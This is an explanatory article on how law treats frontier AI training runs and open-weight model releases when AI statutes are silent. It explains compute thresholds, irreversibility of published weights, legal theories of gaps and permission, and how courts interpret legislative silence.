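# Frontier AI training and open-weight release where AI statutes are silent

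## What are training runs and open-weight releases, and how can a statute be silent about them?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. A company makes one in a training run, a long computation that sets the model's internal numbers. The company then decides whether to keep the model to itself, let customers use it over the internet, or let anyone download those numbers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The laws it describes mostly concern what people do with AI, such as faking a candidate's voice before an election or screening job applicants with biased software. Rules on training a model or publishing its numbers are much rarer.

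A statute is silent about an act when none of its rules requires, forbids or expressly permits that act. A regulator may treat the silence as a gap, meaning a silence that the law's purposes or principles give reason to fill, while a developer may treat it as permission. Which of them is right depends on what the developer did and why no rule covers it.

### What a training run produces

Today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A weight is the strength of one connection. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is slightly better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or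 sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly with selected examples (fine-tuning) and partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A training run produces a file of billions of numbers, called weights. The program code that runs the model fixes its structure, but the weights hold what it has learned, and they are the expensive part to produce. Anyone who has the file can run the model without repeating the training, and can also train it further for their own purposes. The run takes place in data centres that one company controls or rents, but anyone with the file can copy it like any other.

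### Degrees of openness

Developers share models in several ways, and more than one of them is called "open". The table follows Bengio and colleagues' scale and includes some of their examples. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another.

| Access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
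| Hosted application | Type requests into the company's own app or site | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from other software, and sometimes fine-tune the model through the company's service | Claude 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights, run them and alter them | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | Study and rerun the training as well | BLOOM (BigScience), under licence restrictions |

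The important distinction is between offering a model through an API and releasing its weights for download. An API customer never holds the weights, so the company can log requests, refuse some of them, fix a fault for all users at once, or switch the model off. A company that makes an open-weight release gives up all of these controls over downloaded copies.

Open-weight release is not open source as programmers use the term. A fully open-source release adds the training code and data, under a licence that lets people use, change and share them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, object to treating openness as binary and identify eight components of an AI system that a developer may open or withhold independently. Meta's Llama is their best example of the problem with the open-source label. Meta publishes the weights but not the training data or training code, and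 its licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a permissive licence. Both releases are open-weight, but a lawyer applying a statutory exemption for "open-source" models would have to read the licences before treating them alike.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Open-weight release cannot be undone because the weights can be copied. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for download, can delete a file, and Bengio and colleagues accept that deletion is a real obstacle for casual users. But copies remain on other people's machines, and anyone who has one can post it again. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the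 developer also loses the ability to monitor use or trace abuse to its source. They call release one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision.

Releasing weights also makes safeguards easier to remove. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a person who holds the weights can retrain the model to comply. Doing this to a frontier model takes substantial computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

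The evidence suggests that a licence is unlikely to do what technology cannot. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an acceptable-use policy in the documentation of only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. They doubt that such a policy binds a downloader who never agreed to it, and they note that the developer usually cannot detect a breach.

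A legal power of recall meets the same difficulty. Under the EU AI Act (the European Union's general statute on AI), the Commission can have a provider recall a general-purpose AI model from the market, according to its guidelines on such models (European Commission, 2025). A recall can fully withdraw a model offered through an API, but once the weights are published, it can do little more than stop the provider from distributing them further.

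None of this makes release wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concedes that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has not yet occurred, though it warns against taking that as proof of safety. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of releasing models too weak to be dangerous may well outweigh the added risk. Irreversibility matters to the law for the narrower reason that a court can punish a release but cannot reverse it if it later rejects the developer's view that a statute left it free to publish.

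### Four acts

A developer that trains a model and publishes it has done more than one thing, and a statute may treat each differently.

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Few laws impose duties this early, but the EU AI Act does for its most heavily regulated class, models with "systemic risk", which is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm that the most capable models pose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers must notify the Commission when *developing* such a model. The Commission's guidelines describe training that was under way when the duty began as training "with a view to placing the model on the market". It is less clear whether the duty covers a company that trains a model with no such plan.

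Internal use comes next, when the company applies the model to its own research or code without offering it to anyone else. Bengio and colleagues observe that outsiders know little about this, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for infrastructure to alert authorities to internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds. A statute whose duties begin with a sale does not cover internal use, however capable the model.

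Release means giving outsiders access. Legislators often use a single phrase for it, such as "making available", which can cover both an API and a public download, although only the download is permanent.

Use by others means what customers and downloaders then do with a model. The deepfake laws that Curl and Rozenshtein collect regulate this kind of use. A person who publishes a deceptive election video breaks such a law whether the model used to make it was open or closed. The developer's legal position is a separate question.

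### Measuring a training run

A statute that does cover training usually has to specify which models it covers, and most legislators have chosen a compute threshold to do this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to those who exceed it. For a compute threshold, the quantity is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

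A standard rule of thumb gives the total:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses on each piece of input (some designs leave most of their weights unused at any moment). D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of words or other data on which the model trains. The 6 is the number of operations per weight for each token: 2 to pass the token through the weight (a multiplication and an addition), and about 4 to work out how the weight should change.

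Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and well below California's threshold of 10^26. The Commission's guidelines let providers choose their own estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. The true figure could therefore be anywhere between roughly 1.3 and 2.3 × 10^25, but an error of that size would not change the result under either law. With half the data, the estimate would be 9 × 10^24 and the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. A developer could then honestly report a model as below the EU threshold when it is above it.

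The other common method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the run achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, uses this method to estimate about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger one. Using measured rates of chip use for each stage made the estimate about 2.2 times higher than assuming a flat 30 per cent would have. This difference is far larger than the Commission's margin, and it was harmless here only because the model's compute was about one-twentieth of the threshold.

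The formula covers only the training passes, but the guidelines also count some other computation. If a developer generates 100 artificial examples with a model, keeps the best 10 for training and does not publish the data, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It does not have to count safety testing or the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. Leaving out the teacher's training is a large omission, because distillation passes on advanced abilities with little computation.

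### Four situations called silence

People say that the law is silent on training or release in at least four different situations.

The plainest kind of silence is the absence of any AI statute. The United States came close to this even after its government had acted. Its federal reporting rule applied to models above 10^26 FLOP, but it rested on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, not on an Act of Congress, and *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the order as revoked. The revocation also ended the reporting rule, leaving no wording in force to interpret. Where no AI statute exists, the only law left is general law written without AI in mind, such as export control, negligence and copyright.

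More often, a statute exists but its definitions or threshold don't cover the act. Chae and colleagues note that the European and Californian duties to disclose safety risks fall mainly on models above the two thresholds, so the model in the worked example would be covered by one regime but not the other on the day of its release. This situation is the hardest to interpret, because the legislature may have chosen its threshold to leave smaller developers alone, or the threshold may have missed models it was meant to cover. *Beyond Training* relays a list by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a training threshold. One is to use more computation when the model answers questions, which neither the European threshold nor the former American one counts. The legislature would probably have wanted to cover a model that stayed below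 the threshold for that reason.

A duty may also be enacted but not yet in force. Under the EU AI Act, providers that placed general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Colorado enacted its AI Act in May 2024, but when Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in March 2026, the state had delayed its provisions until at least June of that year. It would be odd to call this a gap, because the legislature has decided what the duty is and when it begins. A duty may also be in force but not yet enforceable. The European duties for newer models applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and the Commission maintained that they bound providers throughout.

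Finally, the statute may expressly exempt the act. The EU AI Act relieves providers of some duties if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission reads the exemption as excluding providers who make money from the model, except through optional paid support. Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for granting this exemption without requiring disclosure of the training data. That may be a good criticism, but it concerns the content of an existing rule. The legislature considered open release and set conditions for the exemption. A developer can check its release against those conditions and will owe the ordinary duties if the release fails one.

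An express exemption therefore differs from silence. It gives what legal theorists call a strong permission, which a rule grants, while silence gives at most a weak permission, which is only the absence of a prohibition. Even a strong permission covers only what its wording covers. A provider whom the Act excuses from preparing certain documents cannot use that exemption as a defense to a claim under copyright or export law.

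The other three situations do involve silence, at least for a time, but the statutory text does not show the reason for it. A legislature may have left out training or open release because nobody thought of it or because it wanted developers left alone. Which of these silences are gaps that a regulator or a court should fill, and which are permissions that a developer may rely on?

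## Does the law permit whatever it does not forbid?

A developer that trains a model no statute mentions can argue that the law permits the training because nothing forbids it. Legal philosophers call the principle behind this argument the closure principle, because it would leave no gaps in any legal system. Every act would be either forbidden or permitted, so a court would always have an answer. If the principle is right, an AI statute that does not mention open-weight release permits it.

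The best-known defender of the view that the law permits whatever it does not forbid is Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who wrote *Pure Theory of Law*. If someone sues a developer for publishing a model, and no rule obliges the developer to withhold it, the court will dismiss the claim. For Kelsen, the court has then applied the law, since a legal order that imposes no duty on a person leaves that person free. According to Verenich's *The Gaps in Legal Systems* (2017), Kelsen thought that a judge who claims to find a gap has really found the legal answer too absurd or unjust to apply. Kelsen also accepted that no legal system can prevent every conflict of interests.

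### Raz's argument from the meaning of "permitted"

Joseph Raz came close to Kelsen's conclusion in his essay "Legal Reasons, Sources, and Gaps". As a legal positivist, he thought the content of the law depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, and not on its moral merit. He accepted that the law has some kinds of gap. A gap may arise because a rule is vague, as when a statute exempts "open-source" models and a company publishes its weights under a licence with commercial restrictions. It may also arise because two rules conflict and nothing settles which prevails. Endicott, in *Raz on Gaps*, adds a third source that he finds more surprising. On Raz's account, judges have discretion whenever the law appeals to moral considerations. A ban on "unreasonable" risk would be an example, if deciding what is unreasonable takes moral judgement.

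Raz denied only that silence could produce a gap. His argument is short enough to set out in full. Let L(p) mean that the law gives a conclusive reason to do p, one that settles what the law requires once everything relevant has been counted. Raz defines permission as the absence of such a reason, so a person may omit p exactly when there is no conclusive reason to do it:

P(not-p) = not L(p)

A gap caused by silence would be a case in which the law neither requires p nor permits its omission:

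not L(p) and not P(not-p)

Substituting the definition into the second half gives:

not L(p) and L(p)

On Raz's definition, permitting publication of a model's weights means not requiring that they be kept secret. A gap in which the law neither requires secrecy nor permits publication would therefore be a contradiction, so no such gap can exist.

Raz's logic is sound, but it rules out gaps only through his definition of "permitted", as Navarro (2024) objects in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*. When the law gives no conclusive reason either to publish or to refrain, Raz describes both choices as permitted and sees no gap. Navarro says the law does not regulate such a case, and he cannot see what calling it "permitted" adds. The principle that an act is not prohibited if and only if it is not prohibited is true, but a court cannot use it to decide a lawsuit.

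Navarro's other objection is to Raz's view that a judge must reject any claim that no law supports. On Raz's own theory, such a duty needs a source, such as an enactment or a settled practice. Criminal law usually has one in the principle that there is no crime without a prior law, but private law often does not. Navarro cites the legal theorist Arend Soeteman, who saw no reason why a civil judge should always refuse compensation for a wrong that no rule had specifically forbidden in advance.

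This second objection matters more for AI developers. A prosecutor who charges a company with publishing weights has to identify the offence. But a person injured by a model would probably sue for negligence, and a court can find conduct negligent even if no rule addresses that specific conduct.

### Weak and strong permission

In *Norm and Action* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished between strong and weak permission. On his account, strong permission requires that an authority has considered the act and decided to allow it, while weak permission requires no decision by anyone. Riding a bicycle and training a neural network were both weakly permitted the day after they were invented.

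The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin applied the distinction to the closure principle in *Normative Systems* (1971). They argued that "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" can be two different claims, depending on what "permitted" means.

An act is weakly permitted if the law does not forbid it. In this sense, "the law permits whatever it does not forbid" means only that the law does not forbid what it does not forbid. This is true of every legal system, even one with a single rule about parking, so it cannot show that the rules cover everything.

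Under strong permission, the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted means that, for every act a legal system does not forbid, the system contains a norm allowing it. This would be a substantial guarantee, but it does not hold for every system. *Lagunas, permisos y discreción* (Navarro 2013) reports the thesis that the strong version is true only if the system is complete. Whether a given system is complete depends on what its authorities have enacted, so using the strong version to prove that there are no gaps assumes the conclusion.

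The developer's argument at the start of this section moves between the two senses of "permits". "Nothing forbids it, so the law permits it" is beyond dispute in the weak sense. But the developer usually wants to conclude something more, such as that a court must dismiss a claim or that a regulator should leave the company alone, and those conclusions need a norm to support them.

Some legal systems have enacted a closure rule. Article 19 of the Argentine constitution protects people from being deprived of what the law does not prohibit, and the Czech constitution lets every citizen do anything that the law does not forbid. Article 2(1) of the German Basic Law protects a general freedom of action. Verenich associates continental European systems, and the German one in particular, with the opposite principle, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, but this is wrong as a description of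 private life in Germany. In 1989 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the freedom in Article 2(1) extends to riding a horse in the forest. The rider still lost, because a state statute confined riders to marked trails and the court found the restriction proportionate. An enacted closure rule thus protects people against officials who act without a law, but does much less against a legislature that passes one.

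The Spanish philosopher Juan Carlos Bayón defends a middle position on how much a weak permission is worth, which Navarro's 2013 article discusses at length. Bayón separates true gaps from matters that the law neither regulates nor sets out to regulate. In the second group, he argues, nobody has a duty to act or to refrain, so a judge should dismiss any claim that assumes such a duty. He calls the result an unprotected permission. Other people cannot demand that a developer with this permission stop, but it has no right to keep them from getting in its way. For example, a cloud company may refuse to rent it chips, and a hosting site may decline to carry its weights.

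Navarro finds Bayón's argument insufficient. He separates the meaning of "permitted" from the question of what judges must do, and he distinguishes a final duty to dismiss such claims from a provisional one that other reasons may outweigh. Even if Bayón is right, a developer would first have to show that lawmakers have no ambition to regulate frontier training, which is less plausible now that legislatures have begun writing compute thresholds.

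The Danish jurist Alf Ross criticized the idea of strong permission. He argued that legislatures do not pass laws merely to declare a new activity permitted, and that a permissive rule has an effect only as an exception to a duty. The exemptions in AI statutes fit his description, since each relieves a developer of a duty that the same statute creates. The usual reply is that an express permission can also bind a lower authority. If a national parliament provides that companies may publish model weights, a city council's ban on publication contradicts a superior rule, but it would contradict no such rule if parliament had enacted nothing.

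### Cases with no answer and cases with a bad one

If gaps are possible, lawyers need a way to recognise them. Alchourrón and Bulygin list the properties that a statute treats as relevant, work out every combination of them, and check whether the statute gives an answer for each. Rodríguez, another Argentine legal philosopher, restates their definition: a case is a normative gap in a system if the system does not connect it with any solution.

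A hypothetical statute addresses whether a developer must send its safety tests to a regulator before release. It uses two properties, whether training exceeded 10^26 FLOP and whether the developer publishes the weights, which together give four cases.

| Training above 10^26 FLOP? | Weights published? | Must the developer send its tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
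| Yes | Yes | No rule |

The last row is a normative gap. A developer in that position is weakly permitted to send nothing, since no rule requires it to send anything. The developer in the third row is in a better position because a rule expressly relieves it of the duty.

Suppose a company distils a much larger model into a small one, uses 10^24 FLOP for the training, and offers the result only through an API. The second row covers this case, so the company need not send its tests. A critic may object that the small model is as dangerous as the one it was distilled from, and that the statute should therefore take capability into account. Alchourrón and Bulygin call the omission of a property that ought to count an axiological gap, from the Greek word for value. Guastini (2020), in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin*, explains that a case with such a gap has a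 solution, but a bad one.

Much of what people call gaps in AI statutes are axiological gaps. A compute threshold gives an answer for every model, even if the answer fits some of them badly. Calling a bad fit a gap is a judgement about what the statute should have taken into account, though it can look like a finding about the text. The judgement may well be correct. But although a court can add a rule in the last row of the table without overriding anything, it has to set aside an answer that the legislature gave if it requires the distilled model's developer to report. Verenich thinks the judge in such a case should stay as close as possible to what the original legislator thought relevant.

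The boundary between the two kinds is less firm than it appears in the table, because it depends on how one reads the statute. If a court held that "training" includes the computation spent on the larger model, the distilled model would move to the first row, and there would be no bad answer to call a gap.

### The unplanned gap

German courts apply a statutory rule by analogy to a case the statute doesn't regulate if two conditions are met. First, there must be a *planwidrige Regelungslücke*, a gap in regulation that is contrary to the statute's own plan. Second, the interests at stake must be comparable to those in a case the statute does regulate.

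The first question is whether the legislature left something out by oversight or by choice. Suppose the invented statute was meant to let a regulator see dangerous models before they spread. Published weights spread further than a hosted model does, so leaving out large open models defeats that aim, and the omission looks unplanned. The comparison of interests also favours extending the duty. Suppose instead that the drafters had removed open models from the bill after universities complained about the burden on research. The omission would then be deliberate, and a German court would not extend the duty to open models, even if it thought the universities were mistaken.

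According to Kyosev, a judge reasoning by analogy first checks whether any rule expressly forbids analogy in the matter, and only then looks for a legal rule on which to base the decision. The first step is most likely to protect a developer. German constitutional law forbids courts to create or extend an offence by analogy, and it applies the same ban to regulatory fines. A court that finds an unplanned gap in the law might therefore extend a duty of care in a civil dispute, but it could not uphold a fine against a company for conduct that no existing rule covers.

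Filling a gap can also help the developer. In *Lagunas jurídicas*, Pazos Crocitto distinguishes open gaps from hidden ones. A gap is usually called hidden when a rule's wording covers a case but the rule lacks an exception that its purpose calls for. Read literally, a duty to report every training run above a threshold might cover a safety institute that retrains a company's model to test it. A court could narrow the rule to exclude the institute.

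### When a court may not decline to answer

Roman jurors who were undecided could vote *non liquet*, "it is not clear". Lawyers now use the phrase for a court's refusal to decide a case because the law does not settle the question. It survives mainly in international law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that it could not conclude definitively whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, and many commentators called this a non liquet.

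National courts generally cannot refuse to decide a case because no law covers it. Article 4 of the French Civil Code makes judges liable for denial of justice if they refuse to decide on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. A person who sues over a released model will therefore get a judgment, even if no legislator considered model weights.

Judges must decide every dispute before them, but that duty does not show that the law contains an answer to each one, because it leaves open how they should decide. Kelsen would have the judge dismiss the claim. Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code requires a judge who finds neither a statutory rule nor a custom to apply the rule he would make as legislator. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that legal principles always supply a right answer about the parties' existing rights, which the judge must discover rather than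 choose. Alchourrón and Bulygin held that judges have discretion in a true gap. A developer that relies on silence should therefore find out how its own legal system directs judges to treat silence, because the closure principle alone does not settle this.

### Why the same silence restrains a regulator

When the law is silent, the presumption for public bodies is the reverse of the one for private persons. In a statement lawyers often repeat, the English judge Sir John Laws said that citizens may do whatever is not forbidden, while public bodies may do only what the law allows.

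The classic case is *Entick v Carrington*, decided in 1765. The King's messengers had broken into the house of John Entick, a writer, and carried off his papers under a warrant from a secretary of state. The government could point to a long practice of issuing such warrants but to no statute or precedent that authorised them. The court held the search unlawful because the officials had to show legal authority for taking the papers, even if Entick could cite no rule that expressly allowed him to keep them.

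The rule has exceptions, which affect how a government may act on AI before it has a statute. In Britain, a body created by statute has only the powers that statute confers, but ministers may also do some things that any private person could do. In 2000, a court found that the Department of Health had lawfully kept an unpublished list of people considered unsuitable to work with children, which employers could consult, even though no statute authorised it. English local councils needed a specific power for whatever they did until the Localism Act 2011 gave them a general one. American federal agencies remain close to the strict rule, with only the authority Congress has delegated to them.

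Where an AI statute omits open-weight release, a developer needs no authority to publish, but a regulator needs authority to stop publication, demand a report or impose a fine. A gap in the statute does not give it that authority. Even an unplanned gap is for courts to fill in the cases before them, or for the legislature to fill by amendment. The regulator can fill it only if its rule-making power covers the matter. It may still publish its opinion, invite companies to talk, or look for a power in another statute, as the American government did with export control.

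### Two developers, one model

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, train identical models with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and publish the weights. Alder's country has no AI statute. Birch's country requires developers to file technical documentation with an AI regulator, but exempts those who publish their weights under an open-source licence together with a description of the architecture. Birch meets these conditions. Alder has a weak permission to publish without filing anything, while Birch has a strong permission not to file.

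A novelist sues both companies for copying her books during training. Alder replies that nothing in its country forbids training a model, but that is true only of rules written for AI. Weak permission means that no rule anywhere in the legal system forbids the act, so if copyright law forbids the copying, Alder never had even weak permission. Birch's exemption does not help it either, because it only excuses Birch from filing documents, so copyright law applies to both companies on the same terms.

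If someone sued over harm that the released model had caused, Birch could at least point out that its legislature had considered open release and chosen to reduce the requirements on it. A court might give this some weight, but excusing a company from paperwork does not amount to finding its product safe. If the exemption instead provided that nobody is liable for publishing a model on these conditions, it would be a defence to the whole claim.

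The following year both legislatures pass a statute requiring every developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP to file a safety report. Alder has almost no argument against it, because its legislature has withdrawn no promise. Alder can claim only the ordinary protection against punishment for what it did before the statute took effect. Birch cannot stop its legislature from changing the law either, but it has more arguments. If the new statute leaves the old exemption in place, Birch can contend that a safety report is a kind of technical documentation and that a general duty does not displace a specific exemption. If that fails, it can ask for time to adjust on the ground that it relied on an express assurance. Courts in many European countries take such reliance more seriously than reliance on silence.

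Finally, an official in each country writes to demand the company's training records. Alder may refuse without penalty unless a law gives the official the power to demand them. Birch is in a weaker position, even though it has the stronger permission to publish without filing. A country with an AI statute will usually have given its regulator a power to require information, and an exemption from routine filing does not remove that power. The regulator also has a good reason to use it, because someone has to check that Birch meets the exemption's conditions. Birch will therefore probably have to open its files and show that its licence qualifies.

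## How do courts decide what a legislature's silence means?

When a statute does not mention the act in dispute, a court has to work out why. Lawyers have standard arguments for treating the silence as a choice, as an oversight or as no evidence at all, and an invented clause shows how they work:

*A developer shall publish a safety report before offering a frontier model as a paid service.*

Suppose a company trains a frontier model, publishes no report, and posts the weights online for anyone to download for free. Has it broken the law?

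### One silence, four arguments

A court starts with the statute's wording. "Paid service" does not ordinarily describe a free download, so the clause's wording does not cover the release. Every argument about silence depends on this step. *The Argument From Legislative Silence* (Canale and Tuzet, 2010) shows that lawyers can draw four different conclusions from silence, depending on whether the wording covers the case and whether the legislature stayed silent deliberately.

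| | The legislature was silent on purpose | The legislature overlooked the case |
|---|---|---|
| The wording covers the case | The rule applies, because the legislature made no exception | The court makes an exception, because the legislature would have made one |
| The wording does not cover the case | The rule does not apply, because the legislature did not extend it | The court extends the rule, because the legislature would have done so |

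Their main example is *Smith v. United States* (1993). Smith had offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine, and a federal statute increased the sentence of anyone who "uses a firearm" in a drug trafficking crime. Justice O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court that trading a gun was using it in the everyday sense. She noted that Congress could have limited the statute to guns used as weapons but had not. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that using a gun ordinarily means using it as a weapon, so Congress would have had to add wording to cover a trade. The two justices drew opposite conclusions from the same silence because they disagreed about what "uses" means.

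The free download falls outside the wording of the invented clause, so only the bottom row of the table applies. The developer will argue that the legislature left downloads out on purpose. According to Canale and Tuzet, a lawyer can support that claim with the bill's history, the acceptable consequences of the narrow reading, or the need to avoid conflict with other laws.

The regulator will argue that the legislature overlooked downloads and would have covered them. This is harder to show because it requires judging what people would have decided in circumstances that never arose. Canale and Tuzet borrow an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. Caesar might have used catapults or the atomic bomb, depending on whether we imagine him with ancient or modern knowledge. Similarly, if the legislature passed the clause when every frontier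 model ran on its developer's own servers, its members might have seen no reason to mention downloads. Legislators who had watched several years of open releases might have covered downloads, or exempted them to protect research. Canale and Tuzet think the argument is hard to justify unless the people in the dispute already agree on how to interpret statutes.

### The argument from the contrary

The developer argues that the legislature named paid services and so left free downloads unregulated. Lawyers call this reasoning *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means that including one thing excludes others. *Statutory Interpretation* (2014), by the US Congressional Research Service, gives a tax case as an example. Congress had taxed several categories of ticket sales in detail but had missed one. The Supreme Court refused to add it, because that would have enlarged the statute and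 not merely interpreted it.

The argument that a legislature meant to exclude what it left out is only as strong as the evidence that the drafters were choosing from a set of options. If a statute listed many ways to distribute a model but omitted downloads, that would suggest the drafters had gone through the options. A single phrase such as "paid service" is much weaker evidence, since the drafters may simply have described how companies sold models at the time. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of limit in a case about legal costs in debt collection suits, holding that the argument works only when it is fair to suppose that Congress considered the wider coverage and rejected it.

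Courts can look to other sections of the same statute for evidence of whether an omission was deliberate. If another section required records from anyone "offering or publishing" a frontier model, the absence of "publishing" from the reporting clause would look deliberate. The Supreme Court has said this inference is strongest when Congress was considering both provisions together as it added the differing words.

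Even then, drafts of the bill, other provisions or the purpose of the statute may overturn the conclusion, as Canale and Tuzet point out in *Inferring the Intention*. If the developer's argument succeeds, it shows that the clause requires no report for a free download. This is a weak permission but a fairly secure one, because a German court can extend a rule by analogy only to fill an unplanned gap, and a deliberate omission is not unplanned.

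### Analogy and purpose

The regulator has a good argument for extending the clause by analogy. A free download exposes the public to the same model as a paid service does, and nobody can recall it, so a report before release seems even more necessary. The developer can answer that a company owes paying customers something it does not owe strangers, and that it has revenue from those customers to pay for the testing.

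American courts are reluctant to extend statutes in this way, even when the omission was plainly a mistake. *Congressional Silence in the Supreme Court* (Rotenberg, 1992) describes a statute that distributed money to several Indian tribes after the government broke a treaty. Congressional staff failed to list one small group, and the government conceded in *Delaware Tribal Business Committee v. Weeks* (1977) that the omission was inadvertent. The Supreme Court still left the correction to Congress. Justice Stevens dissented, and Rotenberg agrees with him that a court should correct an obvious legislative error.

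Courts can use a statute's purpose to narrow a rule as well as to extend it by analogy. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether a man could inherit under the will of the person he had murdered. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court made one, reasoning that the legislators would certainly have provided for the case if they had thought of it.

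Few people would dispute that guess, but the purpose of the invented clause is less obvious. It may be meant to warn the public of dangers before anyone can use a model, in which case it should cover downloads. Or it may be meant to protect customers buying a product they cannot inspect, in which case it covers exactly what it should. Canale and Tuzet favour a suggestion by the legal philosopher José Juan Moreso that a court should look for a precise intention if a text is detailed, but may reason more broadly if it is abstract. The clause is fairly detailed, which favours the customer-protection reading.

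The choice is harder if the company posts its weights in March and begins to sell access over the internet in June. The clause plainly requires a report before the June sale, but by then the model has been available to download for three months. If the aim was to warn the public in advance, the clause fails even in a case that it covers. The regulator may argue that this proves an oversight, while the developer may argue that the legislature was concerned with sales all along.

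### The view that silence means nothing

Some judges and scholars distrust all these inferences. One court, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, observed that "not every silence is pregnant". Congress sometimes omits a matter to exclude it, sometimes because nothing more needs saying, and sometimes because nobody considered it.

Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, explains the deeper objection in *Toward a Syntax of the Unsaid* (1982). A bill becomes law only by passing through a fixed procedure, and doing nothing is not part of that procedure. Tribe thinks silence can still matter in two ways. It can form part of the context in which the legislature chose its words, and a constitutional rule can give it legal effect, whatever the legislators were thinking.

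The *Steel Seizure* case of 1952 shows how a constitutional rule can determine the legal effect of Congress's silence. President Truman had taken over the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and no statute allowed it. Congress had earlier refused to grant such a power, and several justices in the majority inferred that it wanted to forbid the seizure. Justice Douglas reasoned instead that the government must pay for property it takes and only Congress can raise the money, so a seizure without Congress's consent is unlawful even if Congress has no view about it. Tribe prefers this argument because the judge has to state and defend a constitutional rule and cannot attribute the decision to Congress.

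Rotenberg reaches a similar view from the opposite starting point. When silence does not help a court interpret an unclear text, he regards it as a blank space that the court may leave or fill. If the court fills it, the judges should admit that the choice was theirs. On this view, the invented clause imposes no duty on a developer who gives the model away, and its silence is not evidence about anything else. A judge who later held the developer negligent for releasing the model untested would be applying negligence law, and could not claim that the reporting clause supported either outcome.

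### Failed bills and other inaction

Lawyers also argue from what a legislature did not do after enacting a statute. Suppose a member introduces a bill two years later to add free downloads to the clause, and the bill fails in committee. The developer will say that the legislature considered the duty and rejected it. The regulator can say that members thought the clause already covered downloads, which is also consistent with the bill's failure.

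*Interpreting Legislative Inaction* (Eskridge, 1988) sorts the American cases by three rules that the Supreme Court sometimes follows. Under the acquiescence rule, Congress accepts an interpretation that it knows about and leaves in place. Under the reenactment rule, Congress adopts a settled interpretation when it passes the same words again. The rejected proposal rule prevents a court from reading into a statute something that Congress voted down.

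The Court has been inconsistent about all of them. In *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), it kept an old ruling that exempted baseball from antitrust law, largely because Congress had enacted none of the more than fifty bills introduced on the subject. In *Helvering v. Hallock* (1940), it overruled its own reading of an estate tax provision, although Congress had left that provision alone while amending others around it. The Court said that to explain such inaction was "to venture into speculative unrealities".

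Silence is weaker evidence of approval when it comes from Congress than when it comes from one person. In Eskridge's example, a woman sends an assistant for soup meat every week, receives beef every time, and never complains, so it is reasonable to conclude that she wanted beef. Congress has two chambers, and members may block a bill for reasons unrelated to its merits. Its membership also changes every two years, while the intention that matters is that of the Congress that passed the statute. Courts also choose which silence to notice. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court relied on Congress's failure to overturn the tax authority's 1970 decision to deny exemptions to racially discriminatory schools. Eskridge notes that Congress had been equally passive before 1970, when the authority held the opposite position.

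Tribe argues that when legislators delete a proposal before enacting a statute, the deletion helps to show what they meant the remaining words to do. He thinks a court cannot reliably infer anything about that choice from a later refusal to act. Eskridge likewise considers a rejection by the enacting Congress the most persuasive kind of inaction. The Supreme Court has also grown more sceptical of drawing meaning from inaction. *Against Interpreting Dead Bills* cites the Court's 1994 statement that nobody can be sure that a failure to act represents approval.

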